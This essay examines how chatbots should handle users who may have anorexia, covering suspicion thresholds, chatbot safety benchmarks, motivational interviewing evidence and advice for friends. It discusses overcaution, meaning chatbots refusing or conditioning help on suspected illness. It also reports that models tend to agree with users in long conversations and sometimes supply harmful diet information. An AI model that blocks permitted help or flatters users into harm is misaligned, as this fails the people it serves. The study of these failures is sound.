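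A defender of compliance could reply that chatbots help people with other risky projects, such as climbing mountains, and that if they are free to decline, they could refuse anything. But a chatbot still needs a reason to decline, though it can be a weaker reason than one that would justify force. Here the possible harm includes death, and the wish may be unstable, since all 36 women in the Norwegian study had wanted to recover at some point. Those reasons apply to the stricter plan but not to every question she might ask about food. A chatbot that refused to discuss food with anyone who seemed to have anorexia would be treating a suspected diagnosis as proof of incapacity.

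Declining can also turn into pressure. *Attitudes of patients with anorexia nervosa to compulsory treatment and coercion* (Tan, Stewart and colleagues, 2010) reports interviews with 29 patients aged 15 to 26, only two of whom had ever been under a formal treatment order. Fifteen said that they had at some time lost their freedom of choice about treatment, often because professionals threatened them with compulsory admission or because their parents consented for them. The researchers call such threats "leverage". A chatbot that would keep talking to the woman only if she promised to see a doctor would be using a mild form of leverage. One chatbot's refusal leaves her with many alternatives, but if every chatbot declined, the effect would be closer to a restriction, and their developers would need a better reason for it.

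All 29 patients accepted compulsory treatment when it was needed to save a life, but most thought it undesirable and unhelpful otherwise. Their relationships with parents and professionals mattered more to them than whether anyone had restricted their choices. Those who resented the restrictions mainly resented feeling dismissed, belittled or punished. One asked professionals always to listen to why a patient resists, and "not to assume you know why". Nearly all the patients were in treatment, and some were grateful in hindsight for pressure from people they had come to trust. A chatbot in a first conversation can't count on such trust. Still, the woman in the example may find it easier to accept not getting the plan than being told that her reason for wanting it is only a symptom.

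## How much suspicion justifies raising it

The woman who asks for a stricter plan has given the chatbot reason to suspect anorexia, but it can't be sure. If it ignores suspicions like this, it will sometimes help a person who is ill to starve, but if it acts on all of them, it will treat many healthy people as patients.

How strongly the chatbot needs to suspect anorexia depends on what it would do next. A healthy dieter can answer a gentle question about how she feels about eating and then get on with her diet. If the chatbot refuses to help her, she loses the advice and may feel accused.

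### A threshold for acting

Suppose that acting on a suspicion does an amount of good B if the person is ill and an amount of harm C if she is well, compared with answering as if nothing were wrong. If p is the probability that she is ill, the expected good is p × B and the expected harm is (1 − p) × C. The chatbot should act when the good is larger, which happens when

p > C / (B + C).

The threshold depends only on the ratio of C to B. If a question does ten times as much good to someone ill as harm to someone well, C/B is 1/10 and the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. If a refusal does as much harm to someone well as good to someone ill, C/B is 1 and the threshold is 50%.

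In this example, all the numbers are invented. Of 10,000 adults who ask a chatbot for diet advice, 200 (2%) have anorexia. A certain remark, such as that restricting is the one thing they are good at, is made by 120 of those 200 and by 294 of the other 9,800. The remark is therefore 20 times as common among people with anorexia, and 29% of the people who make it (120 of 414) have the illness.

This much suspicion justifies asking a question but not refusing to help. About seven in ten of the people asked will be well, which is acceptable only because the question burdens them so little. The chatbot will also miss the 80 people with anorexia who never make the remark.

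The reply to the question is further evidence. If the user says something five times as likely to come from a person with anorexia as from someone without it, the probability rises from 29% to 67%. If she says that nothing is wrong, it should fall only slightly, because people with anorexia who don't think they are ill say this too. If everyone who is well says it, and so do 80% of those who are ill, the probability drops to 25%. This is still above the 9% threshold, but that threshold no longer applies, because asking the same question again would annoy her more and reveal less.

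A second remark as telling as the first would raise the probability from 29% to 89% only if the two remarks were independent. Someone who is proud of her restraint probably also has strict rules about food, whether or not she is ill, so hearing about the rules as well raises the probability by less than that.

Nobody has measured B or C for a chatbot's replies. The rule also assumes that acting helps the person who is ill. If a refusal did her no good, B would be zero and no amount of suspicion would justify it. A partial decline needs its own threshold, which depends on the request. A healthy person loses little if a chatbot withholds a dangerously strict plan, since the plan could hurt her too, but she loses something useful if it withholds an ordinary recipe. The chatbot therefore needs much less suspicion to withhold the plan than the recipe.

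### Cues from someone who sees no problem

A person who doesn't think she is ill won't report symptoms, but the way she talks about food may reveal them. The best cues are much more common among people with anorexia than among other people. Wanting to lose weight is a weak cue because so many healthy people want to.

Pride in restriction is probably a stronger sign of anorexia. Dieters are often proud of a result, such as fitting into old clothes, but fewer are proud of the restricting itself or call it their only talent.

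*Safer for Whom?* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) lists fear of gaining weight, guilt after eating and anxiety about eating with other people among the signs of vulnerability that can appear in an ordinary question. Many healthy dieters feel guilty after a large meal, so guilt after a normal one is a stronger sign. An athlete or someone with coeliac disease may have strict rules about food, but can usually give a reason for them other than weight. It is more concerning when a person can't relax her rules even when she is unwell.

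Pro-anorexia communities also have their own slang and abbreviations. People elsewhere rarely use these terms, so they may be the strongest single cue, although someone who has recovered or a worried parent might also know them.

These judgements about strength are informal. Social media platforms already detect harmful content automatically and might know how well particular cues work, but *Detecting Eating Disorders From Social Media Content* (2026) describes their systems as opaque. A chatbot's developer would therefore have to test the cues itself.

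### Whether chatbots notice the cues

Wang and colleagues tested how chatbots respond when they have only cues like these. They collected 97 questions from an online pro-anorexia community and put them to three open-weight models, GLM, Gemma and Qwen. Each model answered every question once without a biography and 16 times with a short invented one before the question, for a total of 1,649 replies per model.

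The biographies imitated profiles from pro-anorexia communities. Each gave two of the user's gender, race and body mass index (BMI), and 70% also stated that the user had an eating disorder, for example by saying that she was relapsing. Since the question stayed the same, the researchers could see how different biographies changed the model's replies.

Another model, Claude, rated the replies for seven kinds of harm, including encouraging disordered behaviour, helping to hide symptoms and reinforcing narrow ideas about who gets eating disorders. For each harm, a reply earned two points if it was low-risk, one if medium-risk and none if high-risk. The safety score is the total as a percentage of the maximum 14 points, so moving one harm by one level changes the score by about seven percentage points. A reply that gave harmful advice could still be rated high-risk even if it included a warning.

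Biographies that disclosed an eating disorder raised the average score by 10 to 14 points, depending on the model, which is like improving up to two of the seven ratings by one level in every reply. Wang and colleagues seem to have compared these replies with answers to the question alone, so other details in the biographies may account for some of the rise. High-risk ratings were about twice as common without a biography as with one. The models could clearly answer the same questions more carefully, but often didn't until they were given more information about the user.

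When given no biography of the user, the models did best at not helping users hide symptoms. They did worst at handling general diet advice and at not encouraging disordered behaviour. A request for help hiding something usually sounds suspicious by itself, but a request for diet advice sounds normal unless the chatbot takes into account who may be asking. Only 0.04% of replies were outright refusals, so refusing protected few users, if any.

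Disclosure made the models more cautious about advice but lowered their score for challenging mistaken ideas in the question about what an eating disorder looks like or who counts as ill. They often left these ideas unchallenged, so a user who thinks she is the wrong size to have anorexia could get a careful answer and go on thinking so.

The scores may be too generous. A clinician rated 90 of the replies, and the judge model gave the same rating in 74% of cases, rated the risk lower in 18% and rated it higher in 7%. The clinician did not see the original questions, which may explain some of the disagreement, because the risk of a reply depends partly on what the user has revealed. All 90 replies were to questions without a biography. If Claude was more lenient or stricter when it could read one, the measured effect of disclosure would be inaccurate.

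Wang and colleagues tested only single replies of up to 150 words, and they warn that safety may get worse as a conversation goes on. A more basic problem for setting a threshold is that all the questions came from a pro-anorexia community, where suspicion is usually justified. None of the seven ratings penalises treating a healthy person as ill, so a model whose replies raised concern with everyone who mentioned food could score well. To find out how many healthy people a model would treat as ill, researchers would need to run the same test with questions from ordinary dieters.

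### Longer conversations

A user may reveal more over several messages than she would in one. *New AI Benchmarking Reveals Leading AI Chatbots––Including Claude, ChatGPT, and Gemini* (2026), from mpathic, a company that tests models for AI developers, announces a set of benchmarks for such conversations. The eating disorder benchmark, mPACT-ED, uses multi-turn conversations written by licensed clinicians. Some involve symptoms too mild for a diagnosis, and others involve openly disordered eating or people at high risk. Trained clinicians, rather than another model, score whether the chatbot detects the risk, judges its severity correctly and responds well.

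According to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues*, mpathic tested six major models, and all of them did worse on eating disorders than on suicide risk. GeekWire reports that the eating disorder scores clustered around a neutral baseline, and that the models struggled most with risk that looked like dieting, discipline or improving one's health. People often admire all three, which makes the risk harder to spot.

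Claude Sonnet 4.5 came closest to the clinicians' standard and had the lowest rate of harmful behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Flash did better when the risk was high than when the signs were subtle. GPT-5.2 did well on supportive behaviour but was the most likely to provide harmful information, so a supportive reply can still be harmful. All three developers have since released newer models, so this ranking may no longer hold.

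Danielle Schlosser, a psychologist and co-founder of mpathic, told Axios that the quality of advice tends to decline in long conversations and that models tend to agree with the user. The threshold rule requires the opposite. Each further cue should strengthen the suspicion of anorexia, so a chatbot should be more careful in the tenth message than in the first.

mpathic discloses that it works with several of the leading AI laboratories, whose models it may have tested. It sells help with the kind of failure that it reports, and the companies whose models fail may be its customers. These interests could bias its findings in either direction, so a replication by researchers without such ties would be valuable.

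### Recognising anorexia when someone asks for a diagnosis

Chatbots do far better when asked to say what is wrong with someone. In *Benchmarking Generative Artificial Intelligence Against Human Judgment in Eating Disorder Case Recognition*, Linardon and Messer (2026) gave ChatGPT-5.4 written descriptions of a person with a restrictive eating disorder, varying only her weight. They asked the model what the problem was and what treatment it would recommend, and compared its answers with clinicians' answers from earlier research.

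| Weight in the description | ChatGPT named a definite or possible eating disorder | Clinicians did so |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 100% | 47% |
| Average | 100% | 21% |
| Higher | 90% | 16% |

ChatGPT also recommended specialist treatment every time, while at most 35% of the clinicians did. Gemini and Claude gave similar results. ChatGPT's percentages come from giving it the same description 20 times, so they show how consistently it recognised one case, not how many different patients it would recognise.

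The difference in tasks probably explains much of the contrast with the pro-anorexia questions. Linardon and Messer supplied a summary of the relevant facts and asked what the problem was. A user who wants a diet plan mentions those facts among other things and doesn't ask for a diagnosis, so the chatbot has to raise the possibility of illness itself. The two studies also tested different models, which may explain some of the gap. If the task explains most of it, a developer could have a second model read each conversation about food and answer the diagnostic question before the chatbot replies.

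Even when asked directly for a diagnosis, language models are less likely to name anorexia if the signs are unclear. In *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,152 vignettes, half describing obvious anorexia and half ambiguous, and asked ten models for the single most likely diagnosis. The models named anorexia in practically all the obvious cases but in only 23.6% of the ambiguous ones. Rates for individual models in the ambiguous cases ranged from 12.9% to 45.6%, and in all five model families the more advanced version named anorexia less often than the basic one.

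Calling the other 76.4% missed cases would be wrong, because the researchers deliberately added signs of depression to the ambiguous vignettes. In the published example, the client also denies being preoccupied with food or weight, and depression is a reasonable first guess. But a person who values her anorexia might deny this too, and a chatbot that settles on one diagnosis may drop a possibility that was still likely enough to ask about. A 23.6% chance of anorexia would be well above the 9% threshold.

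### Weight, gender and race

Wang and colleagues found that a user's stated weight strongly affected the replies. Gemma and GLM scored about 15 points higher, and Qwen about 25 points higher, when the biography gave a low BMI than when it gave a high one. The questions were identical, and many of the high-BMI biographies said that the user had an eating disorder.

They read this as a sign that the models associate eating disorders with thin people. That may be part of it, but every biography with a BMI also gave a lower one as the user's goal, so the models may have been reacting to the goal as well as the body. A very thin person who wants to be thinner is in obvious danger, while the same wish in a heavier person can look like ordinary dieting. Either way, weight is a poor guide to risk, because people with atypical anorexia can be just as ill at a normal or higher weight. ChatGPT's 90%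 for the higher-weight vignette suggests that a model can avoid this mistake when asked directly.

The gaps for gender and race were generally under five points. Replies were safer for women than for men, and safer for White users than for Black or Asian ones. This fits the stereotype of the thin White woman with anorexia, but McCalla and colleagues found a different pattern. They kept the symptoms identical and changed only the description of the patient, and in the ambiguous cases the ten models named anorexia for:

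- 46.4% of Asian, 25.4% of White, 15.6% of Black and 7.4% of Latino patients
- 29.8% of men and 17.5% of women
- 27.2% of patients with high socioeconomic status and 20.1% of those with low

The models mostly diagnosed Black and Latino patients with depression instead. They were mainly older models, such as GPT-4o, and had to give a diagnosis without explaining it, so the gaps may differ in size when a current chatbot is in conversation. The two studies' results conflict for men and for Asian users, so a developer would have to test each model on the task it will actually do rather than correct for one known stereotype.

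Taking gender into account might seem right for a chatbot, because anorexia is less common in men. Replacing the 2% in the invented example with 0.3%, the top of the range of estimates for men, lowers the probability after the remark to about 6%. This is below the 9% threshold, so the chatbot would question a woman but not a man who said the same thing.

Following the arithmetic here would probably be a mistake. McCalla and colleagues describe anorexia as systematically underdiagnosed in men, ethnic minorities and people with less money, so the estimates may be low partly because doctors missed cases. The 9% threshold is also a guess. If a question did 20 times as much good as harm, the threshold would be just under 5% and the chatbot would ask both of them.

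### Waiting for the user to say that she is ill

The simplest safeguard would be to take special care only with users who say they have an eating disorder. This would trouble very few healthy people, because few of them would say so. Under the rule, though, waiting for near-certainty makes sense only if disturbing a healthy person is far worse than missing someone who is ill. That may be true of a drastic response, but it seems unlikely to be true of asking a question.

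Such a safeguard also misses users who don't believe they have an eating disorder, don't think it relevant or aren't willing to mention it. If the Norwegian woman who started treatment for a problem with tablets had asked a chatbot for a diet at that time, she would have had nothing to disclose. Many people with anorexia who have never had treatment may not have a diagnosis to mention either.

People who disclose the illness have probably already thought about it, and some will have a doctor or therapist. So a safeguard that waits for disclosure gives most of its extra care to people who are more likely to be getting help elsewhere. Under that safeguard, the woman in the example would get the same reply as any other dieter, because she has said nothing about an illness. But she has said that restricting is the one thing she is good at, and that remark is enough for a chatbot to ask what restricting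 does for her.

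## Motivational interviewing: the method and the evidence

In motivational interviewing, the therapist relies on the patient's own reasons for change instead of arguing for it. If a patient says that restricting is the one thing she is good at, for example, the therapist might start by asking what it does for her. Supporters claim that the method helps patients recover and that it keeps them talking to someone they might otherwise avoid. These claims need separate evidence, because a patient could value every session and still keep losing weight.

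### Origins in the treatment of drinking

William Miller, an American psychologist, first described the method in 1983, for people with drinking problems. Treasure (2004), in *Motivational interviewing*, traces it to conversations in which Miller told Norwegian colleagues what seemed to work with such patients. He and Stephen Rollnick, a South African psychologist, published the standard textbook in 1991. Researchers have since run more than 2,000 controlled trials, according to Forsberg, Forsberg and Miller (2025), in *What’s wrong with motivational interviewing?*

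In an early trial that Treasure describes, Miller's team gave drinkers the results of a check-up in either a motivational or a confrontational style. A year later, the confronted group had done worse. In another early trial, some patients had a motivational check-up before entering an inpatient clinic. Three months after discharge, 57% of them were abstinent, compared with 29% of those who had entered without one.

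The usual explanation is that an ambivalent person already knows the arguments on both sides. If a therapist argues for change, the patient is left to argue against it, and she may spend the hour rehearsing her reasons for staying as she is. Treasure adds that people dislike losing a choice and may do the opposite of what someone demands, which psychologists call reactance. Clinicians still find it hard not to argue for change, because most of them took up the work to help people and feel an urge to put things right, which Miller and Rollnick named the "righting reflex".

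Patients' resistance in therapy changes with the therapist's style. Miller's group found that confrontation produced a lot of resistance and that a patient-centred approach reduced it. This is better evidence that therapists cause the problem than the fact that angry or defensive patients tend to do badly, since such patients might have done badly with anyone. In Project MATCH, an American trial with 1,726 drinkers, the angriest patients did best with a motivational treatment. Overall, four sessions of it worked about as well as 12 sessions of either of the two other treatments.

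### How the method works

Therapists often combine motivational interviewing with the stages-of-change model of the American psychologist James Prochaska. Its stages are, in order, precontemplation, contemplation, preparation, action and maintenance. People often slip back to an earlier stage, and some go through the stages several times.

The model's main use is to stop the therapist from getting ahead of the patient. A meal plan may help someone who is preparing to change, but someone in precontemplation can simply refuse it. Miller's team ran into this problem in a trial with drug users that found no benefit. Their protocol required therapists to reach a commitment to change within a single session, and transcripts showed some of them pressing on before the patient was ready. Miller had written the manual and trained the therapists himself, so even an expert's version of the method can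 fail when therapists have to follow a timetable.

The two ideas developed separately, and Miller and Rollnick have relied less on the stages in later editions of their textbook. Forsberg and colleagues concede that nobody has clearly explained why.

In the conversation itself, a therapist relies on four basic skills:

- Open questions invite more than a yes or a no, such as "What does a good day look like?"
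- Affirmations name a real strength or effort.
- Reflections are statements that give back what the patient said, or what she seemed to mean by it.
- Summaries collect several things she has said, so that she hears them together.

The therapist uses these skills selectively. Change talk is what a patient says in favour of changing, and sustain talk is what a patient says in favour of staying the same. The therapist reflects change talk and asks for more, but acknowledges sustain talk without encouraging the patient to build on it. Patients therefore hear themselves make the case for change, which they may find more convincing than hearing it from a professional.

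This steering distinguishes the method from sympathetic listening. Three trials tested whether it adds anything by comparing full motivational interviewing with a version that kept the warmth but did not try to evoke change talk. One found more change with the full method, one found faster change, and the third found no difference after eight weeks. Forsberg and colleagues conclude that the steering probably helps, but they have financial interests in the method. Miller earns royalties from it, and Lars Forsberg part-owns a company that assesses how well people practise it.

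They also compare the method to downhill skiing, which is easy to understand but hard to do well. Treasure describes a study of counsellors before and after a two- or three-day workshop. The counsellors changed how they spoke to clients, but not enough to make a difference to the clients.

### Adapting it to anorexia

Janet Treasure and Ulrike Schmidt, psychiatrists in London, wrote a motivational manual for bulimia in 1997. Elements of the method later went into the Maudsley model for adults with anorexia, known as MANTRA. Himmerich and colleagues say this treatment usually lasts 10 to 20 sessions. MANTRA also helps the patient develop an identity that does not depend on anorexia. In the United States, Kelly Vitousek and her colleagues argued in 1998 that clinicians should explore the advantages of the illness as well as its disadvantages, present changes as experiments, and ask how the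 illness fits the patient's wider values. Josie Geller, a psychologist in Vancouver, developed an interview that measures readiness to change and a short therapy based on it.

Anorexia required some changes to the method. Many patients come to a clinic only because someone else insisted, so Treasure recommends that the therapist start by saying that families or doctors usually prompt a first visit, and ask how this patient came to be there. In her example, the patient answers that her mother keeps nagging and is afraid the patient's heart will stop. The therapist reflects the mother's concern, then asks whether the patient has noticed anything that might give her mother reason to worry. This lets the patient describe a symptom as something that would worry her mother, without first agreeing that she is ill.

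Therapists who treat anorexia also spend more time discussing its benefits than standard motivational interviewing recommends. Since about 2003, practitioners of the standard method have tried not to elaborate on sustain talk, meaning a client's reasons for staying the same, and a long discussion of what anorexia gives someone will produce a lot of it. But a patient who expects everyone to attack the illness may not mention its drawbacks until someone has listened to what they value about it, and a therapist can't suggest other ways to feel safe or capable without knowing that anorexia provides those feelings. Patients can also start to consider change while still seeing the same benefits in the illness, so talking about those benefits may do less harm than the standard advice implies. The trials of motivational treatments for anorexia do not settle which approach is better.

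The therapist can't leave every decision to the patient, who could die of starvation while making up her mind. Geller and her colleagues call the fixed limits on the patient's choice "non-negotiables". A clinic might insist on regular blood tests, or on admission to hospital if the patient becomes medically unstable. Geller advises clinicians to have a good reason for each limit, announce it in advance, apply it consistently, and leave the patient as much choice as possible about everything else. Patients tend to see a limit as a punishment if it comes without warning, and to stop believing in it if the clinician keeps postponing it.

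### An exchange with a patient who praises the illness

Suppose the woman in the example makes her remark to a clinician and adds that other people always give up. The clinician responds with an open question, "What's it like, being good at it?" In asking this, the clinician neither agrees that restricting is a talent nor tells her that it's a symptom.

She says that it makes her feel calm and, for once, ahead of everyone else. "So it's the one place where you don't feel second best," the clinician says. This is a reflection that goes slightly beyond her words to what she seems to mean, and she can correct it if it is wrong. "That takes real discipline" would sound just as warm, but it would praise her for starving herself.

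She agrees, and mentions that she hardly sees her friends now because they always want to go out to eat. This is easy to miss, but it is change talk, because she has named a downside without being asked. The clinician says, "You miss them," and asks what she was like with them before. She says she used to make them laugh. InsideOut Institute's *enhancing motivation to change*, an Australian handout for clinicians, recommends looking back like this at the time before things got bad.

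The clinician affirms two qualities that have nothing to do with food: "You care about being good company, and you've told me something you could have kept to yourself." The clinician then joins the two sides of the patient's account in what therapists call a double-sided reflection: "Restricting makes you feel capable, and it's taking you away from people you like being with." The clinician says "and" because "but" would suggest that the second half cancels the first.

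She says she still doesn't want to stop. The clinician replies, "You're not ready to give it up, and I can't make that decision for you," which avoids an argument and affirms her freedom to choose. The clinician then summarizes the calm, the pride and the missing friends, and asks what she makes of it all.

The medical check is the one thing that is not negotiable, and the clinician says so openly and explains why: "I do need to check your heart and your blood today, as I would for anyone who had been eating this little. What we talk about next time is up to you."

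A confrontational clinician might have answered her first remark with "That isn't a talent, it's an illness, and it could kill you." This may all be true, but she would probably reply that she feels fine and that people are only jealous, and then have to defend those claims. The clinician would have heard two arguments for restricting and nothing about her friends.

A clinician using motivational interviewing can still tell the patient about the danger. In one of Treasure's examples, a patient refuses to gain weight past a certain point. The therapist first acknowledges that she is terrified of eating more, then tells her that her blood sugar runs dangerously low and that her bones are deteriorating. The InsideOut handout describes information about consequences as a potentially powerful tool, but warns clinicians to be careful how they give it.

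Some standard techniques look riskier in anorexia. In an amplified reflection, the therapist overstates the patient's position in the hope that she will retreat from it. A drinker who hears that alcohol has never caused him a single problem may well object, but someone with anorexia who hears that restricting is the only worthwhile thing about her might agree. InsideOut Institute also suggests asking what the worst outcome of carrying on might be. For a patient who connects anorexia with a wish to die, that outcome may be part of the attraction, so the clinician has to be ready to talk about suicide.

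### Whether it improves outcomes

The most direct test of the first claim is a meta-analysis by Fetahi, Søgaard and Sjögren (2022), *Estimating the Effect of Motivational Interventions in Patients with Eating Disorders*. They found 13 randomised trials with 1,322 participants and could combine the results of nine, which had 651 participants.

| Outcome | Trials pooled | Average difference from comparison group | 95% confidence interval |
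|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation to change | 3 | 0.03 | −0.25 to 0.31 |
| Eating disorder symptoms | 8 | 0.02 | −0.20 to 0.24 |
| Body mass index | 6 | −0.04 | −0.21 to 0.14 |

The first two differences are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. Researchers conventionally call a difference of 0.2 small. The third difference is in points of body mass index. All three are practically zero. The intervals include both a small benefit and a small harm, but a large benefit is very unlikely if the trials are sound.

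Fetahi and colleagues rated ten of the 13 trials at high risk of bias and the other three as raising some concerns. All three trials behind the figure for motivation were at high risk, and two of them used unvalidated questionnaires. Only three of the 13 trials were restricted to anorexia. Others included people with bulimia or binge eating disorder, who often hate their symptoms. The result for weight is the most relevant to anorexia, because five of the six trials behind it included patients with the illness. None of those five found a significant difference in weight.

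Many of the comparison groups received another serious treatment, such as cognitive behavioural therapy or the supportive treatment that concentrates on normal eating. In those trials, a difference of zero means that motivational treatment did about as well as the other treatment, not that it had no effect. Five trials did find a gain in some aspect of motivation, but most of their comparison groups had received little, such as a self-help book or a place on a waiting list. In Geller's trial, for example, patients who had the short therapy were less ambivalent about change than those still waiting.

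The trials also tested very different treatments. One was a single session, while another was a course of MANTRA that could run to 36 sessions and included much besides motivational interviewing. If MANTRA does no better than the comparison treatment, nobody can tell whether the motivational part didn't help or whether the two treatments achieved the same result in different ways.

An older and broader review had similar findings. Denison-Day, Appleton and colleagues, in *Improving motivation to change amongst individuals with eating disorders*, examined 42 studies that measured motivation before and after treatment. Motivation generally rose, whether or not the treatment aimed to raise it. Motivational treatments were more effective than low-intensity ones, but the reviewers could not tell whether they were more effective than established therapies. Some of the general rise may not be due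 to treatment, because people tend to start treatment at a low point and those who lose all motivation often leave before it is measured again.

Trials in anorexia alone have also been disappointing. *Motivation-Enhancing Psychotherapy for Inpatients With Anorexia Nervosa (MANNA)* reports a pilot trial in German hospitals, where patients and therapists liked the programme. Patients who received it gained somewhat more weight on average than other patients, but the difference was not significant, and their symptoms improved no more.

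The RecoveryMANTRA trial was larger and tested the method in writing. Cardi, Albano and colleagues (2019) recruited 187 adults with anorexia from 22 UK outpatient services. All received their usual care, and 99 also received six weeks of RecoveryMANTRA, an online programme for the start of treatment, with a workbook and short videos. Each week, according to *The Feasibility of Using Guided Self-Help in Anorexia Nervosa*, these 99 had an hour-long text chat with a student or with someone who had recovered from an eating disorder. These mentors had trained in motivational interviewing.

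After six weeks, the two groups did not differ significantly in weight, the main outcome. Nor did they differ significantly in symptoms, wellbeing or daily functioning, either then or at later follow-ups. At six weeks, the RecoveryMANTRA group was more confident that they could change, but Fetahi and colleagues note that this advantage did not last.

Himmerich and colleagues, who include Treasure, accept that evidence for motivational treatments is lacking. They assume that clinicians will use the strategies anyway, because they regard consistent motivation to change as necessary to start therapy meaningfully. This requirement is hard to meet in anorexia, where motivation can disappear between deciding to eat and sitting down to a meal.

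### Whether it keeps people in the conversation

The most striking result in favour of the second claim comes from *A preliminary study of motivational interviewing as a prelude to intensive treatment* (Weiss, Mills and colleagues, 2013). The participants were patients waiting for a demanding hospital programme in Toronto, and about two thirds of them had anorexia. One group had up to four weekly sessions of motivational interviewing while the other only waited. The analysis included 16 patients from each group. Eleven (69%) of those who had the sessions completed the programme, compared with five (31%) of those who only waited.

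The gap in completion rates depends partly on who was counted. Weiss and colleagues left out four patients who had attended only one motivational session. One seems to have been a woman who became severely suicidal, went into an acute psychiatric unit and later completed the programme. If the other three dropped out, including all four would lower the completion rate to 60% (12 of 20), and the difference from the waiting group would no longer be statistically significant. If the other three completed the programme, the rate would rise to 75%.

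A bigger problem is that the waiting group had no extra time with a therapist. Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that patients may have stayed in treatment because they talked to a supportive person, whatever method that person used. The lead researcher also gave all the sessions herself, as part of her doctorate. The groups did not differ significantly on any measure of motivation afterwards. If the sessions helped patients stay, they may have done so without raising motivation, or the sample may have been too small for the questionnaires to detect a change.

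Another study, of a self-help programme called MOPED that uses motivational interviewing, found a similar gap for anorexia. *Psychotherapies for eating disorders*, a review of recent research, reports that 63% of patients with anorexia who received the programme completed their routine treatment, compared with 29% of those who did not. Among patients with bulimia and related disorders, the figures were 62% and 51%, which the review does not count as an improvement. People with bulimia may need less help with ambivalence, though two small comparisons can't establish this.

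Other results are less encouraging. Weiss and colleagues cite an Australian study in which motivational sessions did not improve completion among inpatients with anorexia. Katzman and colleagues (2010) gave 225 patients with bulimia or a related disorder either a motivational treatment or cognitive behavioural therapy as a first phase, and found no difference in how well they kept to treatment. Denison-Day (2018) tested MotivATE, a web programme for people referred to an eating disorder service, and did not show that it improved attendance. A web page can include open questions, but it can't reflect a person's answers back to them as an interviewer would. Denison-Day also warns that people may not engage with a programme meant to increase engagement.

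Participants in the RecoveryMANTRA trial stuck with its text chats better, with 83% adherence to the sessions. After six weeks, they also had a stronger alliance (a sense of being able to work together) with their clinic therapist than the control group did. This was the clearest difference between the groups (p = 0.005), even though the therapist took no part in the chats. Perhaps talking to a mentor made patients more willing to trust other helpers. Extra attention of any kind might have had the same effect, since the control group had no mentor.

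These findings make it plausible that the method helps some people with anorexia stay in contact. They do not show that any specific technique, such as change talk or reflections, is responsible, or that the method makes people more willing to start talking about the illness. Nearly everyone in the studies had accepted a referral or joined a waiting list. Someone who has told nobody about her restriction may respond differently, or may have more to lose from a bad first conversation.

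### Waller's case against relying on stated motivation

In *The myths of motivation* (2012), the British psychologist Glenn Waller reviewed the outcome research and found little evidence that clinicians can raise motivation in a way that reduces symptoms. He argues that what patients say about wanting to change, which he calls a "manifesto", is not the best guide to how they will respond to treatment. *The myth of motivation* (2010), a post on the blog ED Bites by someone who has had an eating disorder, explains that a manifesto describes what a person wants to do, which may not be what she intends or is able to do.

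A patient's stated determination to recover can even hinder progress, because it may reassure her family and therapist so much that nobody asks whether she is eating more. Waller prefers to look for motivation in what a patient does. On this view, a therapist who spends months drawing out change talk may be waiting for something that follows behavioural change or makes little difference to it.

In a trial, MacDonald and her colleagues compared four sessions of motivational interviewing with four sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy that encouraged patients to set goals and make concrete changes at once. They recruited 44 women with bulimia or purging disorder, a related illness without binge eating, who were about to start intensive treatment at a day hospital. The trial's registration, *Rapid Response to Day Hospital Treatment in Bulimia Nervosa and Purging Disorder* (2014), gives the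 reason for encouraging immediate change: patients whose symptoms stop within the first weeks tend to do better afterwards and relapse less.

The women who worked on immediate change had fewer symptoms over the first four weeks, as Waller would expect. Fetahi and colleagues report that this difference had disappeared by the end of treatment, although these women had a larger reduction in how heavily they judged themselves by weight and shape. The result gives some support to starting with behaviour, at least in bulimia. It is less informative about anorexia, where the first change would be to eat more, which many patients do not want to do. All the women in the trial had also agreed to intensive treatment before it began.

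Early improvement does not necessarily cause later improvement. Patients who improve quickly may have been less ill or had more support at home. Thompson Brenner (2015) found that, of the early changes measured in one group with bulimia, only the change in depression at week four predicted remission six months later. Depression may also be worth monitoring in the first weeks, alongside eating symptoms.

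Waller's opponents can cite evidence that motivation predicts how patients do in treatment. *The roles of autonomous motivation and self-compassion on changes in eating disorder pathology* reports on 56 women in hospital with anorexia. Those who began with more autonomous motivation, meaning that they wanted treatment for their own reasons and not because of pressure, had larger reductions in symptoms. The study used questionnaires to measure both motivation and symptoms, so patients inclined to give hopeful answers could have appeared both more motivated and more improved. Weiss and colleagues cite another study in which readiness to change predicted who would complete a hospital programme, but the researchers measured it four weeks into treatment. By then the patients had already been eating differently, so the finding fits Waller's account equally well.

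The kind of statement a client makes may matter more than how enthusiastic it is. Weiss and colleagues describe research by the psycholinguist Paul Amrhein, who classified what drug users said in motivational sessions. Only statements of commitment, such as "I won't be using," directly predicted whether they changed. Statements that they wanted, needed or were able to stop did predict commitment, so they could still be steps towards it. If the pattern holds in anorexia, Waller is right about wishes, but a therapist could listen for commitment instead.

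It's also possible that motivational work helps only the least motivated patients. On the National Elf Service, a website that summarises health research, Alice Potter takes one trial of cognitive behavioural therapy as a sign that such work may matter for patients who start with low motivation. An average over all patients could hide that benefit. Fetahi and colleagues had too few trials to compare subgroups, so their results can't confirm or rule out this possibility.

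Treasure's advice is closer to Waller's than the dispute suggests. She recommends a motivational style while a patient is undecided and more practical techniques once she commits to change, returning to the motivational style whenever her resolve weakens. In *Can methods that focus on eating behaviour and individual agency improve success rates in recovery*, Troscianko and Leon (2026) argue for treatment that concentrates on eating while leaving the person in control of it. A clinician could follow both approaches with the woman in the example by listening to what restriction gives her and then asking whether she would try one meal with the friends she misses.

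Waller argues that a patient's stated wish to recover is a poor guide to what she will do. The same may be true of a stated wish to stay ill. A patient might agree to that meal while still insisting that she does not intend to give anything up.

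## Voicing concern, and when concern is not enough

A friend, partner or parent with no training in motivational interviewing is often the first to notice that someone has stopped eating. They are advised to do less than a therapist would, but they need to raise the subject, listen, and make it easy to talk again. Some physical signs, however, call for a doctor the same day, and parents of an adolescent with anorexia may have to take over her meals whether or not she wants to recover.

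### What to say first

Mental Health First Aid Australia, which trains members of the public, gives the most detailed advice in its 2024 guidelines, *Eating Disorders*. Two charity guides for friends and families cover many of the same topics: *Worried about a friend or a family member*, from Beat in Britain, and *Talking About Eating Disorders* (2025), from the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) in the United States.

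Official clinical guidelines are less useful to a friend because they address professionals. NICE, which issues guidance for health care in England, warns staff that people with an eating disorder may find it distressing to discuss and may be vulnerable to shame. The American Psychiatric Association's 2023 guideline recommends that psychiatrists screen for eating disorders at every first evaluation, so that the patient doesn't have to bring up the subject.

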